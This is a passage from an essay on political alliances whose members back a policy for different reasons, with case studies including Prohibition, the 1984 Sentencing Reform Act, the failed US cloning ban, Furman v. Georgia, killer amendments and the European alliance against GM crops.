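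Lorenz controls for the number of lobbyists, because a bill may draw in more of them as it advances. Lorenz adds that nobody has shown that progress by itself widens the range of industries a bill concerns, since that depends on its contents. This is a fair answer to the worry that partners join late, but it doesn't rule out that they chose bills that were already likely to pass.

A bill's contents could also explain both its diverse support and its progress. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz analysed 1,007 bills in Congress and found that moderate proposals advance more often than partisan ones. A moderate bill presumably offends fewer people, which may help it both attract a wide range of supporters and pass. Lorenz controls for each bill's subject, but not for how far it departs from existing law.

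Lorenz relied on MapLight, a nonprofit that collects interest groups' public positions on bills. Lorenz, Furnas and Crosson (2020), in *Large-N bill positions data from MapLight.org*, warn that MapLight's research methods affect which bills and positions it covers. The data also cannot include alliances that broke up before taking a position. Partners with sharply conflicting reasons are probably the most likely to break up early, so those that do appear in the data may be unusually good at working together.

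Interest groups may also be forming fewer mixed coalitions than they used to. The political scientists Matt Grossmann and Casey Dominguez found that groups divide into two party camps at elections but cross between them when they lobby on legislation (summarised in The Monkey Cage's *Interest Groups and Strange Bedfellows*, 2009). In *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (2025), Grossmann writes that groups increasingly build coalitions within one party, and take positions outside their expertise to keep those coalitions together. If so, the mixed coalitions of 2005 to 2014 are an uncertain guide to later ones.

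### Voting no from both ends

Opponents can also vote the same way without any coalition. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, studied votes in which both extremes oppose something that the centre supports. Political scientists usually place legislators on a left-right line by assuming that each vote splits the line at one point, with everyone on one side voting yes and everyone on the other voting no. On that assumption, a left-wing Democrat who votes with Republicans against a Democratic bill looks like a moderate. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery instead use a model in which legislators support bills close to their own position and reject bills too far away in either direction.

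The method fitted votes in the House of Representatives of 2019 to 2021 better than standard methods did. It also placed the Squad, a group of left-wing Democrats, at the left edge of their party, whereas the standard methods had placed them among its moderates.

The model also shows why such partners are better at stopping laws than at making them. Suppose positions run from 0 to 10 and legislators vote for any bill within three points of their own position. A bill at 5 loses the member at 1, who thinks it does too little, and the member at 9, who thinks it does too much. If enough members sit at the two ends, the bill fails. But no bill could win the votes of both, because the member at 1 will accept nothing above 4 and the member at 9 nothing below 6. They can pass a law together only on a question where legislators' positions don't follow this left-to-right order.

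### Four campaigns that joined left and right

Hurlburt and Polimedio's *Can Transpartisan Coalitions Overcome Polarization?* (2016) supports the same conclusion, drawing on four campaigns that New America, a Washington think tank, had investigated. They define a transpartisan coalition as an alliance of factions from opposite political sides that agree on a goal without moving towards the centre. A bipartisan deal normally starts with centrists and reaches legislators as a compromise, whereas a transpartisan proposal reaches conservatives as a conservative idea and liberals as a liberal one, each with an endorsement from someone they trust.

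The campaign to imprison fewer people achieved the most. It took shape in Texas after Republicans had won complete control of the state government and had little need to attack Democrats over crime. Conservative activists worked on other conservatives first, while centrist and liberal foundations quietly paid for research. Crime was falling, and the prison industry was a weak opponent. The Pew Charitable Trusts credits the effort with sentencing reforms in 31 states, but Pew was one of its main funders. A smaller prison population would satisfy both the partners who wanted to spend less and those who distrusted the power of the state.

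The campaign against Pentagon spending began in 2011, when progressives joined libertarians and the budget-cutters of the Tea Party movement. They took credit for rallying the votes that kept defence spending within "sequestration", a set of automatic cuts, and spending fell for four years in a row. But the cuts were already law and would take effect unless Congress voted to lift them, so the campaigners only had to prevent a change. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were also winding down, which reduced the budget. After the rise of the Islamic State and Russia's first invasion of Ukraine, defence hawks in both parties left the limits in law but restored much of the money through a "contingency" fund outside the normal budget. Reason's *The Left/Right Alliance That Cut Pentagon Spending*, written from a libertarian point of view, also describes a significant victory followed by lost ground.

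Even without a new war, the partners would have struggled to agree on what to do next, since Tea Party members presumably wanted to cut bombers to shrink the budget, while progressives wanted to spend the money on schools. But the campaign's organisers had held a private retreat to build trust, and people who met through it later worked together on issues from Syria to prison reform.

The opponents of the Common Core, a set of shared school standards in English and mathematics, never worked together in that way. Centrists in both parties had developed the standards. Conservative media figures attacked them, and left-wing activists followed, partly in a backlash against testing. New America called its case study *Parallel Play in the Education Sandbox*, after the way small children play side by side without playing together. Seven state legislatures overturned or suspended the standards, and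 Congress barred the federal government from paying states to adopt them. But the opponents had never agreed on a replacement, and 42 states and the District of Columbia were still using the standards in 2016. Several other states had adopted what both sides considered the same standards under another name.

The alliance between environmentalists and evangelical Christians failed altogether. From 2005 to 2009, environmental funders supported a small group of evangelicals who were teaching young churchgoers to care about the climate. When Congress took up a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits, the funders pushed the group to issue public statements that might move conservative senators. Energy companies pressed evangelical leaders to rein in the campaigners, and the leaders did. The campaigners had not had time to win over their congregations, so the leaders could silence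 them without consequences.

Hurlburt and Polimedio conclude that these coalitions had "more power to disrupt than to construct". Compatible reasons did not decide who won. The evangelicals and environmentalists lost even though both wanted lower emissions, and the Common Core's opponents forced seven states to retreat without sharing an alternative. The strength of the other side seems to have mattered more. Four cases can't establish this, particularly since New America chose them for their interest, and Hurlburt and Polimedio say most of the transpartisan efforts they reviewed fell short of their promise.

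Hurlburt and Polimedio also advise campaigners to choose issues that neither party needs to hold its own supporters together. This is compatible with Junk's finding that diversity helps on salient issues, because Junk measures salience by how many lobbyists are active, while Hurlburt and Polimedio consider what a party can give up without losing supporters. A dispute over solar panels may attract hundreds of lobbyists without dividing the parties. Abortion attracts them too, but a legislator who breaks with the party on it may lose the next primary.

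Hurlburt (2017) looked back on the hopes of 2016, when organisers and think-tank staff had predicted that weakened party establishments would let such coalitions take the lead on more and more issues. They had assumed that the parties would be closely matched and that neither could get its way alone. In January 2017 the Republicans took the presidency while holding both chambers of Congress, so they had less need for allies on the left. That fits Lorenz's finding that diverse support helps less under unified government. The failure of the health repeal later that year, against a very mixed opposition, fits the observation that such alliances are better at blocking.

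### What the studies of repeal leave out

Researchers have also followed laws after enactment, usually with survival analysis, which doctors use to estimate how long patients live. The method estimates the chance that Congress will change a law at a given time if it hasn't already done so.

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, applied the method to the amendment of major American laws since the 1950s. They found that whether a law was later amended depended partly on the circumstances in which it passed. Laws passed under divided government, for example, were more likely to be amended. Such laws need support from both parties, so this may be a sign that mixed backing makes a law less likely to last. But an amendment can repair a law as well as damage it, and a law passed under divided government may be a compromise rather than an agreement for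 incompatible reasons.

Repeal is rarer and harder to mistake for an attempt to fix a law. Ragusa and Birkhead's *Congress in Reverse* (2020) examined repeals of landmark laws since Reconstruction ended in 1877 and found that repeal is most likely when a united party returns to power after a long time in the minority. On this account, a law's survival depends more on its opponents than on its supporters. Disagreement among supporters would endanger it mainly when a united party was ready to exploit the split.

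*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracks spending rather than legal text, so it can detect a programme that stays in law but loses its budget. It covers every federal domestic programme that Congress created between 1971 and 2003. Programmes fared worse when the party make-up of Congress moved away from that of the Congress that created them. This comes closest to a test of what happens when a coalition dissolves, because it compares the people in power now with those who passed the law.

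The three studies record which party controlled what, how far apart the chambers were, or who held the seats, but none measures the backers' reasons. A bill that Democrats and Republicans supported for one shared reason looks the same in these data as a bill they supported because they expected opposite results. Such records can also miss changes in the world, which were largely why defence hawks recovered their money after the Pentagon campaign, while many of the same legislators still held their seats. A proper test would have to classify the reasons each partner gave at the time, from testimony and speeches, and then follow the laws for decades.

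### Three reforms after enactment

Without such a test, the best evidence comes from comparing cases. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) compares several American reforms, including three that had unusual backers and ended very differently from one another.

Airline deregulation has lasted. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which interstate routes and what they could charge, and in forty years it admitted no new major carrier. Airlines that flew only within Texas or California, outside the board's control, charged about half as much for similar distances. Consumer advocates such as Ralph Nader wanted cheaper tickets, while free-market economists wanted competition. One of those economists, Alfred Kahn, became the board's chairman in 1977. Most of the big airlines opposed deregulation, but Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978 and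 closed the board at the end of 1984.

The partners' reasons were compatible because competition that lowered fares would satisfy both. In the 1980s, however, Kahn complained that the government was letting too many airlines merge, and consumer advocates complained about the power of a single airline at some airports. Congress answered such complaints with measures narrower than restoring control of routes and fares. Even after the September 2001 attacks, when the industry was close to collapse, it offered the airlines cash and loan guarantees but did not bring back that control.

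The Tax Reform Act of 1986 traded fewer loopholes for lower rates, but the compromise eroded. It had cut the top rate from 50 to 28 per cent, and Congress raised it to 31 per cent in 1990 and 39.6 per cent in 1993. The increases took away what conservatives had gained and made every remaining tax break more valuable. A $1,000 deduction saves a taxpayer $280 at the 1986 top rate and $396 at the 1993 top rate. Lobbyists had more to gain from reopening loopholes, and conservatives had less reason to keep them shut. In 1997 Congress cut the tax on capital gains and added new credits for children and education.

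Congress reversed the farm reform of 1996 within six years. For decades the government had paid farmers the difference when the market price of a crop fell below a target. The 1996 law replaced this with fixed payments that would shrink over seven years regardless of prices, and it let farmers plant almost any crop. Free-market Republicans saw the payments as a step toward ending subsidies. Many farmers supported the law because prices were high in 1996. The target for wheat was $4.00 a bushel and the market price averaged about $4.30, so wheat farmers would have received nothing under the old scheme but were still paid under the new one.

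Both partners liked the immediate effect, but they wanted opposite responses if prices fell. By 1998 wheat had fallen to an average of about $2.65 a bushel. Farmers asked for help, and Congress voted emergency payments that year and in each of the next three. In 2002 it restored payments that rise when prices fall. The freedom to choose which crops to plant survived, and it was the part of the reform that both farmers and free-marketeers still wanted.

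### How policy feedback works

Patashnik explains these differences mainly by what happened to interest groups after enactment. Political scientists call it policy feedback when an enacted policy creates groups, investments and habits that later sustain or undermine it. Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) gives the best-known example. Social Security, the American state pension, gave older people the income, the free time and a strong reason to take part in politics, and they became its most reliable defenders.

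Patashnik considers whether a reform leads people to make large investments that depend on it, and whether it breaks up the old interest groups. Airline deregulation did both. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports and bought new fleets and reservation systems. Several of the old companies went bankrupt, and new ones formed that had never operated under the old rules. Suppose that in 1978 an airline valued those rules at $100 million, and that it then spent $500 million on a hub that would be useless if officials assigned its routes again. By 1985 a return to regulation would cost it a net $400 million, so it would lobby against the rules it had once defended. Closing the board also made a reversal harder, because anyone who wanted to regulate fares again would have had to create a new agency first.

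Under the farm reform, farmers could accept the fixed payments without building anything that depended on the end of price supports. The same farm organisations went on dealing with the same congressional committees and government department. Congress had only suspended the permanent farm laws of 1938 and 1949, not repealed them, so the old system remained the legal default.

The tax reform spread its benefits so thinly that few people organised to protect them. A taxpayer who gained a few hundred dollars from lower rates was unlikely to notice a new credit for somebody else, while the industries that had lost their tax breaks still had lobbyists. The committees that write tax law also kept their power to grant tax breaks every year.

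The same mechanism fits the sulphur dioxide law of 1990. After it passed, railways spent heavily on capacity to carry low-sulphur coal, which gave them a reason to defend the law. If Patashnik is right, a law can outlast the alliance that passed it because people outside that alliance, even some who fought it, come to depend on the law. The backers' reasons would then matter most in the first few years, before anyone has invested much in the new arrangement.

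Patashnik developed this explanation partly from the cases it explains, and it is easier to call an investment large after the reform has survived. Also, airline deregulation had strong feedback and backers whose reasons were compatible, while the farm reform had weak feedback and backers who wanted opposing next steps, so either difference could account for the results. Separating the two would require a policy whose backers wanted contrary things but which still gave many people something to lose if it were reversed.

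## What happens to a policy when its backers fall out?

Patashnik argues that airline deregulation lasted partly because it broke up the interests that had fought it. By that reasoning, national Prohibition should have been even more secure, because it closed the legal liquor trade, one of the country's largest industries. It was also in the Constitution, so any thirteen of the forty-eight states could block its repeal. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard of Texas, who had sponsored it, said repeal had as much chance as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail, but Prohibition was repealed three years later.

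### Prohibition, 1920 to 1933

The Eighteenth Amendment banned making, selling or transporting "intoxicating liquors". The Anti-Saloon League, a pressure group that worked through Protestant churches, won the amendment by asking politicians for nothing else. The League supported any politician who voted for prohibition, even one who drank, so its allies never had to agree on why they wanted saloons shut. Many churches held that drink was a sin and ruined families. Progressive reformers blamed saloons for poverty and for the party machines that bought votes in them. Employers wanted sober workers, especially once states made them pay for industrial accidents, and John D. Rockefeller Jr. and his father gave the League $350,000. Nativists distrusted the Catholic immigrants who drank in the saloons and the German Americans who owned many of the breweries, and the war with Germany gave them a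 larger audience.

Empty saloons would have satisfied all of these groups, so their reasons for backing Prohibition were compatible to that extent. But they had not agreed on which drinks counted as intoxicating or how much force the government should use. Although many supporters expected beer and light wine to stay legal, the Volstead Act of 1919 set the limit at half of one per cent alcohol. Congress then funded only about 1,500 federal agents for the whole country, and in some places the Ku Klux Klan took up enforcement. Lisa McGirr's *The War on Alcohol* (2015) describes how Klansmen in Williamson County, Illinois, raided immigrants' homes in search of liquor, which was not what the progressives had intended.

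Prohibition did reduce drinking. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991, from evidence such as deaths from cirrhosis and arrests for drunkenness, that alcohol consumption fell at first to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then rose to 60 or 70 per cent of it. The reduction was large, though smaller than the churches had hoped for, but it did not keep the law's backers together.

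Prohibition's supporters left at different times. In 1924 Congress drastically cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe, which nativists probably wanted more than Prohibition. Pauline Sabin, a prominent Republican, had supported Prohibition because she thought a country without drink would be better for her sons. By 1929 she believed that speakeasies and open lawbreaking were worse for children than the saloons had been, and she founded a women's organisation for repeal that soon claimed more than a million members. Her reason was the same, and only her view of the law's effects had changed. The newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst turned against Prohibition the same year, after Congress raised the maximum prison term for a first offence from six months to five years.

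Some of the richest employers turned against Prohibition because of taxes. Before the First World War, liquor taxes had supplied roughly a third of federal revenue in some years, and Congress could afford to lose them only because it had begun to tax incomes in 1913. Pierre du Pont and other wealthy businessmen argued that Congress could cut the income tax, or even abolish it, if it brought the liquor taxes back. The argument became much more persuasive in the Depression, when income tax receipts fell by more than half in two years and legal breweries could provide jobs. Rockefeller announced in June 1932 that he now supported repeal. That November the Democrats, who had promised repeal, won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. The repeal amendment went to specially elected state conventions, which bypassed the legislatures where dry rural districts were strong, and the thirty-sixth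 state, the last one needed, ratified it in December 1933.

The partners' desertion can't be the whole explanation. A campaign for repeal had existed since 1918, and the 1928 election produced the most pro-Prohibition Congress yet, although some of the partners had already left. The Depression moved employers and voters towards repeal at the same time, and then a united party took power after years in the minority, which is when Ragusa and Birkhead find repeal most likely. Prohibition also lacked the kind of defenders that deregulation found in the airlines, because the people who had invested most in it were bootleggers, who could hardly defend it in public. Part of the policy survived because the Twenty-first Amendment let each state keep its own ban, as Mississippi did until 1966.

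### The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984

A law can also stay in force for decades while serving one of its backers far better than another. Until the 1980s, an American federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum, and a parole board later decided how much of it the prisoner would serve. Judge Marvin Frankel attacked this discretion in a 1973 book. Wright, in *Rules for Sentencing Revolutions*, calls him the Thomas Paine of the revolution that followed.

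Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee when it took up sentencing. In a 1998 speech, *Federal Sentencing Guidelines Revisited*, he recalled the evidence. Fifty judges read the same files on twenty offenders, and one judge gave a man three years while another gave him twenty. The Justice Department put sixteen imaginary cases to 208 judges, who all agreed on whether to send the offender to prison in only three of them. Other studies found that black bank robbers convicted in the South were likely to serve thirteen extra months. The public could also learn little from a sentence about how long an offender would serve, since a man sentenced to twelve years might be free after four.

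Liberals such as Senator Edward Kennedy took this as evidence that people were punished unequally for the same crime. Conservatives such as Senator Strom Thurmond took it as evidence that judges were lenient and criminals were released early. Both could support a law that took discretion away. The Act abolished parole and told a new seven-member Sentencing Commission to set a range of months for each combination of offence and criminal record, with the top no more than 25 per cent above the bottom. A judge could go outside the range only in an unusual case, and had to explain why in writing.

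The partners had not agreed on how long sentences should be. The Act instructed the Commission to keep federal prisons from becoming overcrowded, but also to sentence repeat violent and drug offenders at or near the legal maximum. In *The Politics of Sentencing Reform* (1993), Kate Stith and Steve Koh trace how a bill that liberals had conceived partly to reduce imprisonment passed as part of a tough crime package.

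The commissioners also disagreed. Some wanted to grade punishments by what each crime deserved, and others by what would prevent more crime. Sunstein opens his lecture with an explanation of what they did from Breyer, one of the seven commissioners. Asked why the Commission had followed history instead of reasoning out a system, Breyer replied, "we couldn't." He said there were good arguments on every side, and that if you ask a few friends to rank all the crimes by how much punishment they merit, their lists won't match. The commissioners instead studied about 10,000 past cases, worked out what judges had typically done, and started from there.

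This settled their dispute without a theory, but past averages showed only what judges had done, not why, so they had no shared argument to offer when Congress wanted harsher sentences. In 1986 Congress set a minimum of five years for selling 500 grams of powder cocaine or 5 grams of crack. The Commission based its penalties for other quantities on those minimums, although they were well above past practice. By 1991, Breyer reports, Congress had created nearly a hundred mandatory minimums. He said that Congress was riding two horses going in opposite directions, and that minimums stopped the Commission from adjusting a sentence for, say, a courier's small part in a drug deal.

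The end of parole meant that each of these increases added more time in prison. A prisoner with a six-year sentence had usually been able to seek release after two years, but now he would serve just over five, even if he earned the maximum of about 15 per cent off for good behaviour. The Commission was supposed to shorten sentences to allow for this, but legislators had no such duty when they wrote minimums into statutes.

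In a 2004 review of its first fifteen years, the Commission found that people sentenced in 2002 would spend about twice as long in prison as those sentenced in 1984. Longer sentences and more prosecutions helped raise the number of federal prisoners from about 34,000 in 1984 to about 180,000 in 2004. The liberals got some of the equality they had wanted. The economists James Anderson and Jeffrey Kling, with Stith, calculated in 1999 that the expected gap between two typical judges' average sentences fell from 17 per cent to 11 per cent. But the gap between black and white offenders' average sentences widened, largely because of the penalties for crack. In 2003 Congress made it harder for judges to sentence below the guideline range, and Kennedy introduced a bill to undo the change.

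The Supreme Court loosened the system before Congress did. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), five justices held that the guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because they required judges to raise sentences based on facts that no jury had found. A different group of five chose the remedy. According to FindLaw's *The Supreme Court's Sentencing Guidelines Decision*, they could have stopped judges from finding such facts. Instead, in an opinion that Breyer himself wrote, they let judges continue and made the guidelines advisory. Only Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined both groups, so each of the other eight justices had voted against half of the result. Taylor points out in *How to End Interbranch Warfare On Criminal Sentencing* that Ginsburg didn't explain how her two positions fitted together.

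The conservative partners now lost some of the certainty they had wanted. A writer for the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' organisation, complained that sentences again depended on which judge a defendant happened to get. Research by the economist Crystal Yang supports him on that point. She found that differences between judges doubled after the guidelines became advisory. Many liberals welcomed the ruling. They had originally campaigned against judges' discretion, but after twenty years of long sentences it had become their best hope of shorter ones. Taylor feared that House Republicans would respond with many crude new minimums. Congress eventually moved the other way, and in 2010 it greatly narrowed the difference between the penalties for crack and powder cocaine.

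### The ban on human cloning that never passed

Liberals and conservatives passed a sentencing law and then quarreled over it. The alliance against human cloning never got a law through Congress, although nearly every member agreed with half of what it asked for.

To clone an embryo, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell, giving the embryo the same genes as the person who supplied the cell. If a doctor implants the embryo in a womb, it might become a baby. If researchers grow it for a few days and remove its stem cells, hoping to make tissue that the patient's body will not reject, the embryo dies. *Human Cloning*, a report for Congress (Johnson, 2002), describes two competing House bills from 2001. David Weldon, a Florida Republican who opposed abortion, wanted to ban both uses, with penalties of up to ten years in prison. James Greenwood, a Pennsylvania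 Republican, wanted to ban only attempts to make a baby.

Weldon's bill attracted support from the left as well as the right. The legislative director of the National Right to Life Committee, the main anti-abortion group, told National Journal that its purpose was to stop people destroying embryos. *Odd-Couple Pairing in US Cloning Debate* (Abate, 2001) reported that feminists who joined the campaign feared cloning would turn women's eggs and wombs into commodities. The Nation's *Fusion Biopolitics*, which made the left-wing case for the alliance, also warned that companies were patenting human embryos and might build a commercial form of eugenics. Bernie Sanders, then a congressman, supported stem cell research but voted for the total ban. In a statement quoted by KQED, he said he was worried about the long-term goals of a powerful, profit-driven biotechnology industry. Tom DeLay, a leader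 of the Republican right, borrowed environmentalists' language, comparing cloning embryos to strip mining.

A total ban would have satisfied both camps, but they wanted contrary things to follow it. Opponents of abortion hoped that the law would protect embryos in general. Supporters of abortion rights dreaded that, and many would not criticise research cloning at all, for fear of raising the moral status of the embryo. That is the explanation in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*. (The Center was itself a left-wing critic of cloning and ran a petition for a moratorium.)

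The House passed Weldon's bill in July 2001 by 265 votes to 162. The bill did not need its left-wing backers to pass. The Washington Examiner's *Strange Clonefellows* counted 21 supporters who had voted for abortion rights at least 75 per cent of the time. If all 21 had voted no, the bill would still have passed, by 244 to 183.

They might have mattered more in the Senate, where a bill on a controversial subject usually needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate. In January 2002 the activist Jeremy Rifkin released a statement supporting a total ban on cloning, with nearly seventy signatories, most of them from the left. The National Right to Life Committee began to cite the support of environmental and women's groups in advertisements aimed at two Democratic senators, and several signatories became alarmed. The American Prospect's *Sins of Petition*, a hostile account from a magazine that favoured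 research cloning, reports that the historian Howard Zinn regretted signing and admitted that he hadn't really known the issues. Others switched to the Center's petition for a moratorium, but some of its signatories withdrew too. The sociologist Herbert Gans said that the right-to-lifers' use of the petition had changed its political meaning, and the philosopher Michael Walzer thought it had brought the signatories too close to Senator Sam Brownback, who sponsored the total ban in the Senate.

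Zinn had signed something he didn't understand, so he is a poor example of a mixed alliance. Gans and Walzer are better examples because they had no objection to the petition's wording but disliked the effect their names had once the other side advertised them. The alliance was valuable to Brownback only if he could show it to Democrats, and doing so drove away some of the left-wing partners.

They probably could not have saved the bill by staying. In June 2002, *U.S. Senate Braces for Historic Votes on Human Cloning*, in the National Right to Life Committee's own newspaper, NRL News, conceded that neither side had 60 votes. Brownback tried to attach a cloning measure to a bill on terrorism insurance, but the Senate shut it out by voting 65 to 31 to limit debate, as Russo reported in *Cloning ban delayed*. Brownback then tested support for a temporary moratorium, and supporters of research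 cloning offered to regulate it more closely, but neither offer broke the deadlock. The House passed Weldon's ban again in 2003, and the Senate again did not vote on it.

Congress could have banned the cloning of babies and left the dispute over embryos for later. But abortion opponents thought that Greenwood's version would let scientists create embryos only if they destroyed them, and they preferred no law to that one. The biotechnology industry endorsed a ban on cloning babies in 1998, but the Center says the industry made no effort to pass one after the Senate blocked the broader ban. Each side valued the ban on cloning babies mainly as a way to win the dispute over embryos, so neither would let it pass alone.

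President Bush's Council on Bioethics had the same argument on a small scale. Its members voted unanimously against cloning to make a baby, though Johnson records that they couldn't agree whether the reason was safety or one of several moral objections. Nine of the seventeen voting members supported research cloning in June 2002, but two of them changed their votes, and in July the Council voted ten to seven to recommend a four-year moratorium. Those two had no ethical objection to the research and wanted time for discussion, but most of the other eight opposed the research itself, so the ten would have wanted different things when the four years were up.

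### *Furman v. Georgia* and the states' reply

Opponents who lose to a divided alliance may not need to break it up if they can meet the objections of its most moderate members. In June 1972 the Supreme Court overturned the death sentences of William Furman and two other men by five votes to four. In a short unsigned order that gave no reasons, the Court held that executing them would be cruel and unusual punishment, which the Constitution forbids. Each of the five justices in the majority wrote a separate opinion.

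William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall thought the death penalty unconstitutional in every case. William Douglas objected that juries with unlimited discretion had used it against poor and unpopular defendants, and black defendants above all. Potter Stewart compared a death sentence to being struck by lightning, because only a random handful of the people convicted of equally terrible crimes received one. Byron White thought juries imposed it so rarely that it no longer deterred anyone.

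The ruling emptied the country's death rows of more than 600 prisoners, but it did not end American executions, as some observers had assumed it would. Douglas, Stewart and White had objected to the way states chose who would die, not to execution itself. Chief Justice Warren Burger pointed out in his dissent that legislatures could meet their objections by giving juries standards or by narrowly defining the crimes that carried death. Within four years about 35 states had passed new death penalty laws. Some, like North Carolina, made death mandatory for certain murders, which left juries no discretion over the sentence. Others, like Georgia, held a separate hearing on the sentence, required the jury to find at least one aggravating circumstance from a list, and had the state's highest court review every death sentence.

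In July 1976 the Court upheld Georgia's new law in *Gregg v. Georgia* by seven votes to two. Stewart and White voted to uphold it and Douglas had retired, which left only Brennan and Marshall in dissent. On the same day the Court struck down North Carolina's mandatory death penalty law by five to four, and the majority again disagreed on the reasons. Three justices held that a jury must consider each defendant as an individual, while Brennan and Marshall would have struck down any death penalty. Executions resumed in January 1977, and the states and the federal government have since executed more than 1,600 people.

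A single majority opinion in *Furman v. Georgia* would have been clearer than five separate ones, but it probably would not have stopped states from restoring the death penalty. Only Brennan and Marshall held that the penalty was unconstitutional in all cases, an objection no new statute could have met. An opinion that all five justices could sign would have had to rest on something close to the complaint about arbitrary selection, and the states would have rewritten their laws to meet it. A majority of five can go only as far as its least committed member will. In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the Court turned this into a rule for reading its own divided decisions, telling lower courts to follow the narrowest of the grounds that supported the result.

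Public support had also grown, which must have encouraged the legislators. Gallup found that 50 per cent of Americans supported the death penalty for murder in March 1972 and 66 per cent in 1976. Rising crime explains some of the increase, and resentment of the ruling may explain some more.

### Splitting a coalition on purpose

Prohibition's opponents waited for some of its backers to leave, and states worked around the Supreme Court's 1972 ruling. Opponents may also be able to divide an alliance deliberately, whether it wants school funding or limits on AI. They usually do this by adding a provision that one partner cannot vote against and another cannot accept. Political scientists call this a killer amendment, and the best-known example concerns race.

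In 1956 the House considered a bill that, according to Time, would have spent $1.6 billion on 300,000 schoolrooms. Two years earlier the Supreme Court had ruled against segregated schools, and most southern states were defying it. Adam Clayton Powell Jr., a black Democrat from New York, proposed to withhold the money from any state that did not comply with the Court. The political scientist William Riker reconstructed the preferences of the three main groups roughly as follows.

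| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrats | Aid with the amendment | Aid without it | No aid |
| Southern Democrats | Aid without the amendment | No aid | Aid with it |
| Most Republicans | No aid | Aid with the amendment | Aid without it |

Suppose that any two groups make a majority. Northern and southern Democrats both prefer the original bill to nothing, so it would pass if the House voted on it unamended. But the House votes on amendments first. Northern Democrats and Republicans both prefer the amended version to the original, so they add the amendment. The House then chooses between the amended bill and nothing, and southern Democrats join Republicans to defeat the bill.

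The real votes followed this pattern. Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122* records that the House adopted Powell's amendment by 225 to 192. The House then rejected the bill by 224 to 194. Nearly a hundred members, almost all Republicans, voted for the amendment and then against the amended bill.

Northern Democrats could have escaped the trap by voting against the amendment. On these assumptions, the original bill would then have passed, giving them their middle choice instead of their worst. Riker thought their voters stopped them, since few northern members wanted to explain at home why they had voted to pay for segregated schools. Finocchiaro and Jenkins argue in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* that, more generally, a killer amendment works only if it brings in a second issue that matters greatly to voters and that they can grasp at once, so that a tactical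 vote looks like a betrayal.

Whether the amendment sank the bill is still in dispute, because the House never voted on the bill without it. If a majority had opposed school aid all along, the bill would have failed without Powell's amendment. Critics of Riker point to 1957, when the House rejected an anti-segregation amendment to a similar bill and then killed the bill anyway, as a chronology in the Clarence Mitchell Papers' *1957-1960 Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation* shows. Mackie (2003), in *Assuming irrational actors*, adds that the same northerners who had failed to vote tactically in 1956 voted tactically in 1957, so their voters cannot have made tactical voting impossible.

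The evidence on the other side is the party whips' private counts from 1956, which nobody had used until the political scientist C. Lawrence Evans and colleagues published them in 2003. Enough southern Democrats had answered "yes" or "leaning yes" for the original bill to pass easily. Unlike the 1957 vote, these counts bear directly on the 1956 bill. But a southern member in 1956 could promise his support at little risk if he expected Powell's amendment to pass and give him an excuse to withdraw it. In 1957, when there was no such excuse, the bill lost by 208 votes to 203, so three votes the other way would have saved it. Most likely, the 1956 bill had a small majority at best, and Powell's amendment made it a clear loser.

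Such cases seem to be rare. Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched every recorded vote in the House from 1953 to 2004 and found 134 bills that failed on final passage. The House had first adopted an amendment by recorded vote on only 26 of them, and after closer study just five of the bills, including the one Powell amended, appeared to have failed because of the amendment. The search can't detect bills that party leaders never brought to the floor because they feared an amendment, and such threats may do more damage than the votes themselves.

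The person who offers the amendment doesn't have to want the bill dead, either. Powell wanted integrated schools and offered similar amendments for years. The Harvard Crimson's *Powell's Amendments* argued in 1963 that they endangered welfare bills, did very little for civil rights, and delighted conservative Republicans. An amendment meant to wreck a bill can also pass without wrecking it. In 1964 Howard Smith, a Virginia segregationist, moved to add sex to the kinds of job discrimination that the Civil Rights Act would forbid. Historians disagree about whether he meant to wreck the bill, but its supporters accepted the addition and it became law.

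Title VI of the same Act barred federal money from any programme that discriminated by race, extending the rule in Powell's amendment to all federal aid. After that, nobody could split the supporters of school aid by proposing the amendment. The following year Congress passed the Elementary and Secondary Education Act, the first large programme of general federal aid to schools.

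## Why did the European alliance against genetically modified crops hold for so long?

Prohibition lasted less than fourteen years, but an equally mixed alliance has kept genetically modified (GM) crops out of nearly every field in Europe since the late 1990s. Scientists add genes to these plants, usually from another species, and most often to help them survive a weedkiller or make a protein that kills insects. The European Union (EU) still lets farmers grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize called MON810 from the American company Monsanto, and most of it grows in Spain. But in 2026 the EU loosened its rules for plants altered by newer methods, and several old members of the alliance voted for the change.

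### The partners and their reasons

Environmental groups such as Greenpeace feared that the new genes would spread to wild plants, and saw the crops as another step towards industrial farming. Consumer groups wanted people to know what they were eating. Their cause gained force in March 1996, when British ministers admitted, after years of reassurance, that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people. The first American cargoes of GM soya reached European ports that autumn. Organic growers, whose rules forbid GM seed, could lose customers if pollen drifted in from a neighbour's GM crop. Small farmers expected a few companies to own the seed they sowed, and feared cheaper imports from the huge farms of the Americas. Supermarkets mainly wanted to avoid a boycott.

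Rural conservatives had their own reasons for opposing GM crops. In Bavaria, the governing Christian Social Union (CSU) spoke of protecting God's creation and the family farm. In September 2008 the party lost its majority in the state parliament for the first time in 46 years. The following April Ilse Aigner, a CSU politician and then Germany's agriculture minister, banned MON810 maize, to the dismay of many German scientists. German farmers had sown only about 3,000 hectares of it the year before, mostly in the east, so the ban cost Bavarian farmers very little. Hungary's conservative government went further and put a commitment to GM-free farming in the 2011 constitution.

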